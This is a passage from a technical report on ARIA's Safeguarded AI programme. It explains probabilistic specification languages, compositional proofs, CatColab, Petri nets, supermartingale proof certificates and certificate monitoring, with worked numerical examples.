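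ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It funded 22 projects, an average of about £160,000 each if it spent the full amount. ARIA planned a second phase from September 2025 to September 2026, with an estimated budget of £1.9 million, in which one lead author would turn the results into a single, dissertation-length definition of the language.

### Known and unknown odds

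The language had to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller can assign a probability to each possibility, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller knows the possibilities but not their probabilities.

Suppose a town loses power only if two lines fail in the same storm. The lines fail independently, each with probability *p*, and engineers know only that *p* is between 1% and 3%. The chance of losing both lines is *p*², which is between 1 and 9 in 10,000. A Bayesian who thought 1% and 3% equally likely would average the two results and get 5 in 10,000. If the limit is 6 in 10,000, the system passes on the Bayesian's figure but fails if the limit has to hold for every value of *p* the engineers cannot rule out.

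ARIA suggested credal sets as a starting point for combining the two. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. ARIA also wanted models to allow for partiality, meaning that a process may give no answer, like a program that never finishes.

### A specification for a grid

Take this requirement for an AI system that controls a grid: *the chance that grid frequency leaves its safe band within an hour exceeds the do-nothing baseline by at most 1 in 10,000.* In a probabilistic temporal logic, it becomes:

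*for every m in M: P(m, c)[◇≤60 ¬safe] − P(m, 0)[◇≤60 ¬safe] ≤ 0.0001*

- *M* is the set of world models that the engineers cannot rule out, and *m* is any one of them.
- *c* is the AI controller, and *0* stands for doing nothing.
- *P(m, c)[…]* is the probability, in model *m* with *c* in charge, that the statement in brackets comes true.
- *safe* is true whenever the frequency is inside its band, say 49.5 to 50.5 hertz, and *¬* means "not".
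- *◇≤60* means "at some moment in the next 60 minutes".

The symbol *◇* makes this a temporal logic, because it lets a formula describe a whole course of events instead of one moment. ARIA required only linear inequalities between the probabilities of statements at particular times, joined by "and" and "or", with a richer temporal logic as an option. A modeller can express the grid formula in this basic form by adding a flag to the model that is set when the frequency first leaves its band and then stays set. The probability that the flag is set at minute 60 equals the probability that the frequency has left its band by then.

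The same *m* has to appear on both sides of the minus sign. Suppose the weather may be mild or severe, with unknown odds, and the frequency leaves its band in 1% of mild hours and 5% of severe ones, with or without the controller. The difference is zero in either kind of weather, but a program that subtracted the best case without the controller from the worst case with it would report an increase of four percentage points. The language therefore needs a way to record that two parts of a calculation depend on the same unknown. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) provides one by giving each Knightian choice a name, following earlier work by Jack Liell-Cock and Sam Staton. The paper describes the use of such models for safer AI as "still hypothetical".

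The formula also permits something that ARIA's original definition of harm did not. Suppose that in 10,000 hours the frequency would leave its band 50 times if nobody acted. The controller prevents 40 of these excursions but causes 30 in hours that would have been safe. The total falls from 50 to 40, so the controller easily satisfies the formula. Under the definition in ARIA's first thesis, the 30 new excursions count and the 40 prevented ones do not, so the controller exceeds the limit thirtyfold. That version would read:

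*for every m in M: P(m)[unsafe with c, and safe with 0] ≤ 0.0001*

A counterfactual query of this kind requires a model that can replay the same hour with the same random events but without the controller. Structural causal models can do this, and ARIA had put them on its list. ARIA's 2026 thesis includes both probabilistic temporal logic and "counterfactual queries". Someone would still have to choose between the two formulas, and a proof checker can't make that choice because it depends on what people should tolerate.

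### Why category theory

Category theory studies mathematical objects through the arrows between them and how those arrows combine. ARIA backed it because Petri nets, circuits, hybrid automata and the syntax trees of computer programs are all diagrams of objects connected according to rules, so a theorem about combining diagrams in general would apply to each of them. ARIA thought building the toolkit around any one formalism would limit what people could later do with it. It listed several categorical approaches in its call but was open to others, and some of the 22 projects are mainly about probability, automated verification or learning theory.

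The practical attraction is composition, which means building a large system from smaller ones and deriving facts about the whole from facts about the parts. Suppose a wind farm is connected to a battery. Engineers have verified that the wind farm's output changes by at most 5 megawatts a minute, assuming gusts stay below 25 metres a second. They have also verified that the battery supplies the grid smoothly, assuming its input changes by at most 6 megawatts a minute. To show that the connected system supplies the grid smoothly in those gusts, they only need to check that the wind farm's limit of 5 is within the battery's limit of 6.

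Without a composition theorem, they would have to examine the two parts together. If each part has 1,000 possible states, the pair has a million, and a system of ten such parts has 10³⁰. Checking the ten parts separately means examining 10,000 states plus the wiring between them. Separate proofs also make maintenance easier. If the operator replaces the battery, the wind farm's proof remains valid, whereas a single new feature in seL4 had affected proofs throughout the kernel.

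This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, goes back to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli in the 1980s. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, restate it for a broad class of systems. For each part, someone has to prove two statements:

*if the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe;*

*if the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.*

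Someone has to prove that, when the parts are connected, their guarantees and any assumption about the outside world together imply every part's assumption. The whole system then stays safe if it starts safe.

This reasoning is sound even when the parts form a loop, as when the wind farm and the battery rely on each other, because each part's output depends only on its present state. If all the parts are safe now, their outputs meet the guarantees, so their inputs meet the assumptions, and therefore all the parts are safe at the next step. The same argument applies at each later step.

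#### Two kinds of arrow

David Jaz Myers of the Topos Institute, a non-profit research group that specialises in category theory, leads an ARIA project on double categorical systems theory. Matteo Capucci, an independent researcher, leads a project on the logics that go with it. A double category has two kinds of arrow, rather than the one kind in an ordinary category, and the theory uses both.

Engineers can connect systems, as a cable connects a wind farm to a battery, or compare them, for example by mapping a detailed model of a battery onto one that records only its charge. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, treat a "systems theory" as a choice of what counts as a system, an interface, an interaction and so on. Once someone has made those choices for, say, differential equations, the same general results about connecting and comparing apply. In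 particular, the two operations must be compatible, so that connecting simplified versions of the parts gives a simplified version of the whole.

Comparison is also useful for proofs. Capucci and Myers show that if every step of a detailed system corresponds to a step of a simpler one, a safety proof for the simpler system also covers the detailed one. Nora Ammann's defence of inexact but sound models relied on a similar idea. The theorem applies only once someone has established the correspondence, and engineers still have to use measurements to establish it between a model and a real grid.

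### Composing Lyapunov functions

The statements about the wind farm are either true or false. Engineers who work with differential equations more often want to know whether a system settles down after a disturbance, and by how much. Their standard tool is the Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number, like height in a bowl. The number is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. An engineer who finds such a function can show that the system returns to rest without solving its equations.

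Real components also receive disturbances from outside, so Capucci and Myers use a version of stability that Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. It requires that a system's distance from rest never exceed the sum of two amounts, one that depends on where the system started and fades over time, and one that depends on the largest disturbance.

A heated room is a simple case. Let *x* be the room's error in degrees and *a* an outside disturbance, with time in hours:

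*rate of change of x = −x + a*

Take *φ = x²* as the Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is *2x(−x + a)*, or *−2x² + 2xa*. Since *2xa* is never more than *x² + a²*,

*rate of change of φ ≤ a² − φ.*

So *φ* falls whenever it is larger than *a²*. Now add a second room of the same kind, which nothing disturbs except a draught from the first room at half strength, *x₁/2*. For this room,

*rate of change of φ₂ ≤ (x₁/2)² − φ₂ = ¼φ₁ − φ₂.*

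Adding the two inequalities gives

*rate of change of (φ₁ + φ₂) ≤ a² − ¾φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ a² − ¾(φ₁ + φ₂).*

The sum of the two functions therefore works for the pair of rooms. If the disturbance is never more than 1 degree an hour, the sum settles at or below 4/3, so neither error settles above about 1.15 degrees. (Solving the equations directly gives 1 degree for the first room and half a degree for the second. The bound is correct but cautious, which is typical of the method.)

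The connection used up a quarter of the decay that made the rooms stable. Capucci and Myers call this quantity slack. They show that certified parts joined by certified wiring form a certified whole, as long as some decay is left over. The whole's Lyapunov function is the sum of the parts' functions, and its slack is the sum of their slacks. This avoids having to search for a Lyapunov function of the whole system. A building with 100 rooms needs 100 functions of one variable and a check of the wiring, instead of one function of 100 variables.

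The result has practical limits. If the draught reaches the second room at full strength, the slack is 1 and no decay remains, so the simple sum proves nothing. The rooms are still stable, as *4x₁² + x₂²* shows, but somebody has to think of weighting the first room more heavily. An engineer who joined rooms with half-strength draughts one at a time, adding a quarter to the slack each time, would reach a slack of 1 at the fifth room, whereas checking the wiring of all five at once gives a slack of only a quarter. Software based on the theorem would need to choose weights and groupings well, and Capucci and Myers leave implementation to future work.

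Stable systems in series were already known to be stable, and Capucci and Myers use Sontag's treatment of that case as their example. They swap the two systems' assumptions in places, an error a proof checker would catch, but their general definition gives the correct condition. They contribute one rule that covers wiring diagrams of any shape and has the same form as the true-or-false rule. However, the Lyapunov case did not fit the general construction in the first half of their paper, so they had to build a separate one. This is a small warning for the larger project, since differential equations are near the top of ARIA's list and stability is among the most common questions people ask about them.

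### Logics of numbers and pictures

The Lyapunov result uses numbers instead of true and false, and "is at least" instead of "implies". Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey lead a project to develop this idea into a full quantitative predicate logic, and Capucci is on their team. ARIA says the logic should connect specifications for machine-learning components with specifications for the physical systems that contain them.

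One reason to want such a logic is to train neural networks. If a rule says that frequency must stay below 50.5 hertz, an ordinary logic gives the verdict "true" at both 50.0 and 50.49, while a quantitative one can give the margins, 0.5 and 0.01. A neural network learns by small adjustments that improve a score, so it can learn from a margin but not from a verdict that stays the same until the rule breaks. It is difficult to choose what "and" and "or" should do to numbers. If "A and B" takes the smaller of two margins, "and" keeps its ordinary meaning, but improving the larger one doesn't raise the network's score. Other choices reward improvement in both but can give a good total score when one of the rules is broken.

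Another group of projects uses string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them. The diagrams are exact mathematical expressions, and a user reasons by redrawing them according to fixed rules. Randomness changes which rules are valid. For example, one rule replaces copying a box's output with copying its input and running the box on each copy. This is valid if the box adds 1 to a number, but not if it flips a coin, because two copies of one flip always match, while two separate flips match only half the time.

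Fabio Zanasi's project at University College London set out to find complete sets of such rules for several kinds of random process. A set is complete if its rules can turn any diagram of a process into any other diagram of the same process. Pawel Sobocinski's group in Tallinn aims to combine such diagrams with first-order logic so that people can draw specifications as well as models. These are ARIA's descriptions of what the teams intended. The diagrams are appealing because a domain expert may find them easier to audit than a page of formulas, but experiments are needed to show whether experts find errors more reliably in them.

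Projects on supermartingale certificates and on ULTIMATE, a framework for stochastic models, are closer to practical verification.

### CatColab

Of the theory track's outputs, the Topos Institute's CatColab is the easiest for an outsider to try. It runs in a web browser and lets several people edit a formal model together, with ordinary text around it. The institute announced a "pre-alpha" version in October 2024 (*Introducing CatColab*) and described it as being in early alpha in May 2025 (*Growing the Topos tech team*). It meant CatColab to serve modellers in science and engineering and to test the institute's new mathematics.

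A user first chooses a logic, which determines what kinds of things the model can contain. The available logics include ones for database schemas, cause-and-effect diagrams and Petri nets. The user then builds a model and runs analyses on it, such as a simulation. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab*, the software keeps models strictly separate from the results derived from them, so two people can run different analyses on the same model.

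Version 0.4 of CatColab, released in late 2025, let users of some of the simpler logics compose models by placing one inside another (Topos Institute, *CatColab v0.4*, 2026). The institute's example is a small model in which prey feed predators and predators reduce prey. The user inserts it twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, and specifies that both copies share the same rabbits.

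Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) extended this to Petri nets in March 2026. Its example starts with a standard model of an epidemic, where people move from susceptible (*S*) to infected (*I*) to recovered (*R*). The user imports this model and adds a vaccinated group (*V*) and a step leading to it from *S*. CatColab then derives the equations. With *β*, *γ* and *ν* as the rates of infection, recovery and vaccination, they are:

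*S′ = −βSI − νS*

*I′ = βSI − γI*

*R′ = γI*

*V′ = νS*

The user can add vaccination without editing the original model. This adds one term to the first equation and introduces a fourth equation. The four rates of change still sum to zero, so the total population stays constant. Making this change by hand is easy when the model has four groups, but it becomes error-prone when there are forty.

CatColab is still at an early stage as a verification tool. Version 0.4 can prove whether a Petri net, a simple kind of model, can get from one arrangement of tokens to another. It can also run random simulations, which could estimate the probabilities in the grid formula for one model at a time but could not prove a bound for every model in a set. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026), presented at a workshop in July, addresses the problem of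 connecting CatColab to Decapodes, a separate program for models of physics such as fluid flow.

There is little evidence of outside use of CatColab, and most of its known users are close to its developers. In January 2026 Topos Institute wrote that the software was ready for serious conversations with experts in other disciplines to start, and mentioned a planned workshop on global health. Nathaniel Osgood, who builds computer models of public health, wrote on the institute's blog in July 2025 about using CatColab to build models. The institute also offers paid consulting on applications. Within Safeguarded AI, the Topos team works alongside other groups that build tools for people and AI agents, including the software company HASH and the research lab Ink & Switch, according to Ink & Switch's *Tenfold*. CatColab is working software with regular releases, including version 0.6 in June 2026.

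### A common language of Petri nets

Other teams in the programme settled on a more specific candidate for a common language, stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets. They are investing in this formalism, according to a September 2026 post in the ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), where teams publish working notes. ARIA had named it in its 2024 call as one of the approaches it would welcome.

A plain Petri net shows what can happen and in what order. A step, called a transition, can fire when there are tokens in the places that feed it, and it then moves tokens on. The extended version adds several things:

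- **Data on tokens ("colour").** A token can stand for a particular van and carry its age and the date of its last service. A condition called a guard can then block a transition depending on the data.
- **Random delays.** Each transition that is able to fire draws a random waiting time, and the shortest wins. If deliveries happen at a rate of 2 an hour and breakdowns at 0.01 an hour, a van breaks down before its next delivery with probability 0.01/2.01, or about 0.5%.
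- **Continuous change.** While a token waits in a place, its data can follow a differential equation, so that food loses freshness or a machine wears out.

Together these cover much of what the grid example needs. The post applies the formalism to an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. Its diagrams come from Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator made by HASH.

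Two examples in the post show why specifications need review. One is a food product that expires three months after production. The other is a guard that lets a product ship only if it has more than a year of shelf life left, so the food product could never ship. The examples are separate illustrations and were not meant to be run together, but a proof checker would have accepted both because they are logically consistent.

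### The definition and the closed projects

ARIA compared its highest hope for the theory track to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which proposed storing data as tables with a precise mathematical meaning. SQL grew out of this idea, and most business databases still use it. ARIA repeated the comparison in its May 2026 thesis, now with AI agents as the main users.

At that point ARIA still aimed to deliver the reference definition. In August 2026 ARIA's programme page also called the definition the "intended output", but this is weaker evidence because ARIA had not changed that wording since announcing the projects. The second phase was due to end that September, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

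By August 2026 ARIA had marked 7 of the 22 projects as closed and 15 as active:

| Closed project | Lead | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Core representation for Safeguarded AI | Ohad Kammar | One calculus for random processes, into which other formalisms could fit |
| String diagrams for probabilistic processes | Fabio Zanasi | Complete rules for redrawing diagrams |
| Learning-theoretic AI safety | Vanessa Kosoy | Guarantees for agents that learn under Knightian uncertainty |
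| Probabilistic protocols | Nobuko Yoshida | Communication between components that is correct by construction |
| Categorical programming | Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs | A programming language for category theory itself |
| Randomised distributed systems | Alexandra Silva | Logic for programs that are both random and concurrent |
| Tensor contraction | Stefano Gogioso | Faster algorithms for verifying neural networks |

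Closure does not mean that a project failed. ARIA had always planned to end the first grants in September 2025 and ask teams to apply again, and a project may have finished its work. Projects could also change direction. Alex Kavvos's began as "Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics and World Models" and became "Event Structures as World Models". Still, Kammar's project had the stated aim closest to a single core language. ARIA had also wanted to merge Kosoy's treatment of Knightian uncertainty with one from computer science. The computer-science version now seems more likely to end up in the definition, because Kosoy's project is closed and Staton's is still active.

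### Whether a general language is premature

ARIA arguably asked for the general language too early. It commissioned the theory before choosing any applications, and acknowledged that it could not set numerical targets for the theory projects until applications teams supplied test problems. Codd's model addressed a problem that owners of large databases already had. It was also narrow, representing everything as a table, whereas ARIA's list included about twenty kinds of model.

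Generality also limits what a computer can prove automatically about the systems a language describes. Even for hybrid automata alone, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system will reach an unsafe state. ARIA said it was more concerned with how briefly the language could describe a system than with how much computation the description would need. That is a reasonable priority for a modelling language, but a gatekeeper for a power grid would have to finish its check in time to prevent a blackout.

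ARIA replies that engineers would work in small languages suited to their fields, rather than in one enormous language, and that the common layer underneath would let them connect the results. An engineer could then use fast methods for the parts that permit them. Evan Patterson of the Topos Institute develops a similar view in *Changing the frame* (2026), an essay in the ARIA SgAI Notebook. Patterson thinks that language designers have pursued generality for too long. Restrictive languages catch mistakes, and people avoid them mainly because they are hard to change when something doesn't fit. Patterson proposes keeping the restrictions but making them easy to change. Patterson considers this feasible now because AI has made formal material easy to produce, which increases the need for precise rules, and because the mathematics of translating between languages has matured.

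Patterson's example uses American airline data, in which each flight belongs to a one-way journey and each journey to a ticket. The data also link flights directly to tickets. An AI model can propose the rule that both paths from a flight lead to the same ticket, and a conventional checker then tests the rule against every row. If the rule holds, the direct link is redundant and the user can delete it. Many of the rules that AI models proposed held, and the checker caught those that did not, so the proposals are useful even though nobody has to trust them, as with proofs. But the checker shows only that a rule fits the data so far, and a person still has to decide whether it should bind future data.

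This convincingly answers the charge that ARIA is building a language for everything. It is less convincing as a defence of writing the definition now, because it depends on moving models between languages, which is the least developed part. By early 2026, CatColab users could combine models within some logics. Topos's general description of the software lists combining models from different logics as a future feature, but it lists composition as a future feature too, so it may be out of date. The teams that needed to model trucks and gas supplies chose one existing formalism and extended their tools for it. If those models work, the definition's author will have real examples to generalise from, as Codd did.

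## Proof certificates and models of real systems, 2024–2026

With a suitable language, engineers can state that the chance of a blackout must stay below some limit, but they then have to show that it does. Simulation can only estimate the chance, whereas a proof certificate can bound it for every starting state and over unlimited time, because it reduces a question about the whole future to a condition on a single step.

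Two of ARIA's theory projects develop proof certificates for systems with random behaviour. Mirco Giacobbe leads one at the University of Birmingham and Alessandro Abate leads the other at Oxford, and their groups often publish together. ARIA lists both projects as active.

### Bounding the risk of a random system

For example, suppose a quantity *x* starts at 2. At each step it rises by 1 with probability 0.3 or falls by 1 with probability 0.7, and the system is in danger if *x* ever reaches 10. Falls are more common, but a run of rises could still take *x* to 10.

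A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never more than its present value. A gambler's money behaves like this if every game in the casino is fair or favours the house. A supermartingale certificate is a function *V* that turns the state of a system into such a sequence. It has to meet three conditions:

- *V* is never negative.
- In every safe state, the expected value of *V* after the next step is no more than *V* now.
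- In every dangerous state, *V* is at least some fixed positive number *K*.

It then follows that

*probability of ever reaching danger ≤ V(starting state) / K.*

To see why, suppose the probability of reaching danger is *q*. A gambler whose money follows *V*, and who stops on reaching danger, ends up with at least *K* with probability *q* and never has less than zero. The expected money is therefore at least *qK*. These games cannot raise expected money above the starting sum, so *qK* is at most *V*(starting state). This is Ville's inequality. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, set *K* to 1 and trace the rule to a 1965 paper by Harold Kushner.

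For the quantity that starts at 2, *V(x) = (7/3)ˣ* is a certificate. A rise multiplies *V* by 7/3 and a fall multiplies it by 3/7, so on average one step multiplies it by

*0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.*

*V* is always positive, and *K* is (7/3)¹⁰. The risk is therefore at most (7/3)² / (7/3)¹⁰ = (3/7)⁸, which is about 0.11%, or 1 in 880. That one line of arithmetic covers infinitely many states and all future time. (In this case the bound is also the exact risk. Usually it is cautious.)

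The conditions also rule out using *V* for a backlog of orders, which cannot go below zero. If *x* is the backlog, a fall at 0 leaves it at 0, so the average multiplier there is 0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.4, and *V* is no longer a certificate. *V* should fail here because the backlog can never drift far below 10, so it keeps getting chances to grow and will certainly reach 10 eventually. The engineer would need a bound over a limited period instead.

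### Having a computer find the certificate

Someone had to come up with the number 7/3, a step that Abate, Giacobbe and Roy automate with templates. Their program takes a formula with unknown coefficients, such as *a + bx + cx²*, turns the conditions on *V* into conditions on *a*, *b* and *c*, and uses the solver Z3 to search for values that satisfy them.

One of their tests is a gambler who has 10 coins, wins a coin with probability 0.51, loses one with probability 0.49, and stops only when ruined. The true chance of ruin is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 67.0%. The program proved these lower bounds:

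| Highest power of *x* in the template | Chance of ruin is at least | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.0% | 9 seconds |
| 3 | 54.5% | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 60.1% | 24 seconds |
| 5 | 62.1% | 88 seconds |

An exponential template, like (7/3)ˣ, gave an upper bound of 67.1%, which is nearly exact. So the choice of template matters a lot, and polynomials suit this problem badly. The program can also find a setting for a controller while it searches for the certificate. Five such problems took between 0.7 and 13 seconds each. But the properties in all these tests concern a single number *x*. A power grid has thousands of changing quantities, and the solver's work grows steeply with the size of the formulas.

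The larger contribution of Abate, Giacobbe and Roy's paper is the first certificate that can bound the probability of any property in linear temporal logic. This includes properties of endless behaviour, such as "if faults keep occurring, repairs keep happening too". Earlier certificates could bound the probability only of particular kinds of event, such as reaching a target or staying out of danger. In the new certificate, a function like *V* bounds the chance that the system ever leaves a chosen region, and further functions prove that a system that stays in the region has the property with certainty.

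A system can have such a property and still have no certificate under a given set of rules. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gambler at a casino that lends money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on a fair coin while solvent and an unfavourable coin while in debt, with no limit on winnings or debts. The gambler will certainly end up in debt for ever. However, the expected time until the gambler first falls into debt is infinite, so no certificate can exist under rules that require it to drop by a fixed amount at every solvent step.

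Their new rules are complete, meaning that a certificate exists whenever the property holds with certainty. If the property holds only with some probability, a certificate exists for a bound as close to that probability as desired. They proved this for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which includes the casino but not systems with continuously varying states, such as temperatures or positions. The theorem guarantees that a certificate exists but does not help a program find it.

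### Neural networks as certificates

A neural network can serve as a very flexible template, with its coefficients set by training instead of a solver. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues used networks this way to verify chip designs, with partial funding from ARIA.

Chips are not random, so the certificate is simpler than a supermartingale. It is a ranking function, a number that has to fall at every step on which a desired event has not yet happened. The number cannot fall for ever, so the event must happen eventually. The paper's example is a controller for a buffer that repeatedly fills up to seven packets and empties. To prove that the buffer keeps becoming full, the network outputs 14 just after the buffer has been full, then one less at each step, reaching 1 when it is next full.

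The procedure has five steps:

1. Simulate the design from random starting states with random inputs, and record each pair of successive states.
2. Train the network on these pairs. Where the value has to fall, the penalty is *max(0, V(next) − V(now) + ε)*, which is zero only if *V* falls by at least a small margin *ε*. Training has to bring the total penalty to exactly zero.
3. Round the network's weights so that a solver can handle it with whole-number arithmetic.
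4. Ask the solver for any clock cycle, from any state and with any input, in which the rounded network breaks the rule.
5. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and train again. If the solver shows that there is none, the design has the property.

The training does not have to be rigorous, because the fourth step covers every case. Users still have to trust the solver and the software that translates the design for it, as users of Dafny and Verus do.

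Giacobbe and colleagues tested their method on 194 tasks from ten standard designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The method used small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons, and proved 180 of the tasks. A leading commercial tool proved 156, the academic tools nuXmv and ABC proved 117 and 57, and a second commercial tool proved none.

The neural method failed on all ten tasks from a video controller because training got stuck before the penalty reached zero. The leading commercial tool solved all ten. On a simple serial transmitter, the older tools took less than a second and the neural method took a few minutes. Judging by the results for each design, the neural method and the leading commercial tool together would have solved at least 192 of the 194 tasks.

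Checking the certificate took longer than training the network on 97% of the tasks, although certificates are supposed to be hard to find and easy to check. Training took less than a minute on 70% of the tasks, and only four needed more training after the solver's check. The solver is therefore the main limit on scale, since a bigger network gives it more to check. Checking still took much less time than verifying the design without a certificate, at least on the tasks where the other tools ran out of time.

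#### Random systems

Networks are harder to use for random systems because the condition on *V* concerns an average over all possible next states. If the state varies continuously, the solver also cannot check states one at a time. A common approach is to divide the region into small cells and prove the condition for each cell, allowing for variation within it. With 100 cells along each axis, a system with six variables needs a trillion cells.

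By 2026 researchers had trained neural networks to certify that a random system reaches a target while avoiding danger, and that it stabilises. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) note that no method existed for learning certificates for temporal logic in general. They propose taking them from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Many such systems learn a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect from each state, giving less weight to later rewards.

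Suppose a system earns 1 at every step once it has reached its target for good, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Being at the target is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and being one, two or three steps away is worth 9, 8.1 or 7.29. Subtracting each value from 10 gives 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71. This difference falls with every step towards the target, as a certificate should. Abate, Contro and colleagues proved that, with suitable rewards, the same subtraction gives a certificate for any property in linear temporal logic, provided that the system has the property and does not take too long on average to make progress.

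They tested this on a maze of 20 by 20 cells, in which a third of all moves go sideways by accident. They wrote eight specifications, such as reaching a certain zone without ever falling into a hole, and for each one they made one policy that satisfies it and one that does not. The certificates passed the check for all eight good policies and failed for all eight bad ones. PRISM, an established program for verifying random systems, gave the same result every time.

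This confirms the theorems but doesn't yet extend what engineers can verify, since PRISM can handle a maze of this size by itself. The team also calculated the value functions exactly and left learned ones to future work. A learned value function is only approximate, and an error in one small region of the state space is enough to invalidate a certificate, so a solver would still have to check the function over the whole space.

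### When the model is wrong

All these certificates depend on a model. Suppose the quantity that starts at 2 really rises with probability 0.4, not 0.3. The risk of reaching 10 is then (2/3)⁸, or about 3.9%, which is 34 times the certified figure. A proof checker would still accept the proof, because it is valid for a model in which the quantity rises with probability 0.3, but it doesn't apply to the real system.

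The 0.3 probability of a rise is usually estimated from data. An engineer who saw 30 rises in 100 steps would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.39. At 0.39 the risk is 2.8%, about 25 times the risk at 0.3. After 3,000 rises in 10,000 steps, the top of the interval would be about 0.309, where the risk is 0.16%.

A more cautious certificate uses *V(x) = (3/2)ˣ*. If the probability of a rise is *p*, one step multiplies *V* on average by *2/3 + 5p/6*, which is at most 1 whenever *p* is at most 0.4. The certificate proves a risk of at most 3.9% for every such *p*, so the engineer does not have to know which one is right. This uncertainty about *p* is a small case of the Knightian uncertainty that ARIA wanted its language to express. The bound is weaker, however, and would fail a limit of 1% even if the true probability were 0.3. The certificate also does not help if *p* is really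 0.45, or if rises come in clusters, as they might in a heatwave.

#### Monitoring a certificate

Engineers can also monitor the real system for signs that the certificate no longer applies. A single rise in *V* doesn't show this, because *V* only has to hold steady or fall on average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that treats the monitoring as a series of bets.

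The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step it bets part of its wealth that *V* will rise by more than the certificate allows. If the certificate is sound, each bet is fair at best, so the monitor's wealth is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so a monitor that raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

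In the example with the certificate (7/3)ˣ, a monitor could stake a quarter of its wealth each time, so a rise would multiply its wealth by 4/3 and a fall would multiply it by 6/7. If the true probability of a rise is 0.4, the wealth takes about 140 steps on average to reach 20. But eight rises in a row would take *x* from 2 to 10 and the wealth only to about 10, so *x* would reach the dangerous level before the monitor raised an alarm.

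The team's experiments show a similar mixture. They changed simulated systems so that the certificates failed, and ran each one 50 times. Their best monitor for local faults gives more weight to past observations from states near the present one:

| Change to the system | Runs with an alarm | Median delay, in observations |
|---|---|---|
| Building with 12% heating loss | 50 of 50 | 732 |
| Building with 8% heating loss | 50 of 50 | 3,043 |
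| Water tanks with burst probability 0.45 | 34 of 50 | 28,507 |
| Water tanks with burst probability 0.35 | 0 of 50 | – |
| Controller weakened by 20% | 50 of 50 | 2,264 |
| Controller weakened by 5% | 16 of 50 | – |

If a sensor reported once a minute, 3,043 observations would take about two days and 28,507 would take almost three weeks, which may be soon enough for a building but is far too slow for a car. The team also tried 16 pairs of neural controllers and neural certificates from an earlier project, LogRASM. When they tested for any average increase in *V*, this monitor raised an alarm in 43% of the runs, and two simpler monitors did so in about 11%.

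These results support the monitor that Nora Ammann had offered as a defence of guaranteed safe AI, for large, lasting errors in slow systems. An alarm shows that the certificate has failed, not that the system is about to do harm, and the team left how to respond for future work. A monitor also uses only observed events, so if the model leaves out a rare disaster, the monitor has no evidence of the omission until the disaster happens.

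### ULTIMATE and linked models

A real system usually needs several models, and a number computed from one is often an input to another. Radu Calinescu's ARIA project team at the University of York built the ULTIMATE framework for such systems and describes it in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025).

Take a lorry and a depot, with invented figures. One model gives the chance that the lorry arrives late, and another gives the chance that the depot misses its next dispatch. Each depends on the other:

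*late = 0.04 + 0.2 × missed*

*missed = 0.02 + 0.5 × late*

An engineer who ignored the links would use 4% and 2%. Solving the equations together gives 4.9% for a late lorry and 4.4% for a missed dispatch, which is more than double the original 2%. Solving two equations takes only school algebra, but with a dozen models in different formalisms, some in continuous time and some with unknown probabilities, an engineer can easily pass on an outdated number or run the calculations in the wrong order.

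ULTIMATE works out which models depend on which, plans the calculations and sends each to suitable software, such as a probabilistic model checker (for example, PRISM), a numeric solver or an optimiser. It can also estimate a model's inputs from data using frequentist or Bayesian methods, and the choice can matter. If a refrigeration unit has made 50 trips without a failure, the simplest frequentist estimate of its failure rate is zero, which would be very weak evidence for a safety case. A Bayesian who started by treating every rate as equally likely would estimate 1 in 52, or about 1.9%.

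The team demonstrated ULTIMATE on a set of case studies of software-intensive systems, and plans to extend it to more domains and have it choose parameters automatically. ULTIMATE keeps the numbers in a set of models consistent with each other and with the data, a practical problem that certificates don't address. It cannot detect a link between models if nobody has specified it.

### The application projects

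ARIA's applications track was supposed to introduce these methods to industry. In its call, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for about ten teams. It also planned a second phase of £8.4 million a year later, which did not go ahead in that form. Nine projects began work in 2025, in areas including energy, telecoms, driving, clinical trials and supply chains. If ARIA spent the full £5.4 million, the projects received an average of £600,000 each.

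ARIA had asked for teams that wanted to build products with its gatekeeper. No gatekeeper existed, so much of the early work was about what information a gatekeeper would need.

In telecoms, Net AI has a project called "Safeguarded AI for Energy Savings in Radio Access Networks", which Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, listed as active in April 2026. A radio access network consists of the masts and base stations that connect phones to the rest of the system. An operator can save electricity by switching some of them off when few people are calling, but this may leave somebody without a signal. Controlling when to switch them off looks like a good candidate for a certificate because there are few possible actions, the limit on lost coverage is easy to state, and operators can compare a model with their own traffic records every day.

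#### Medicines in transit

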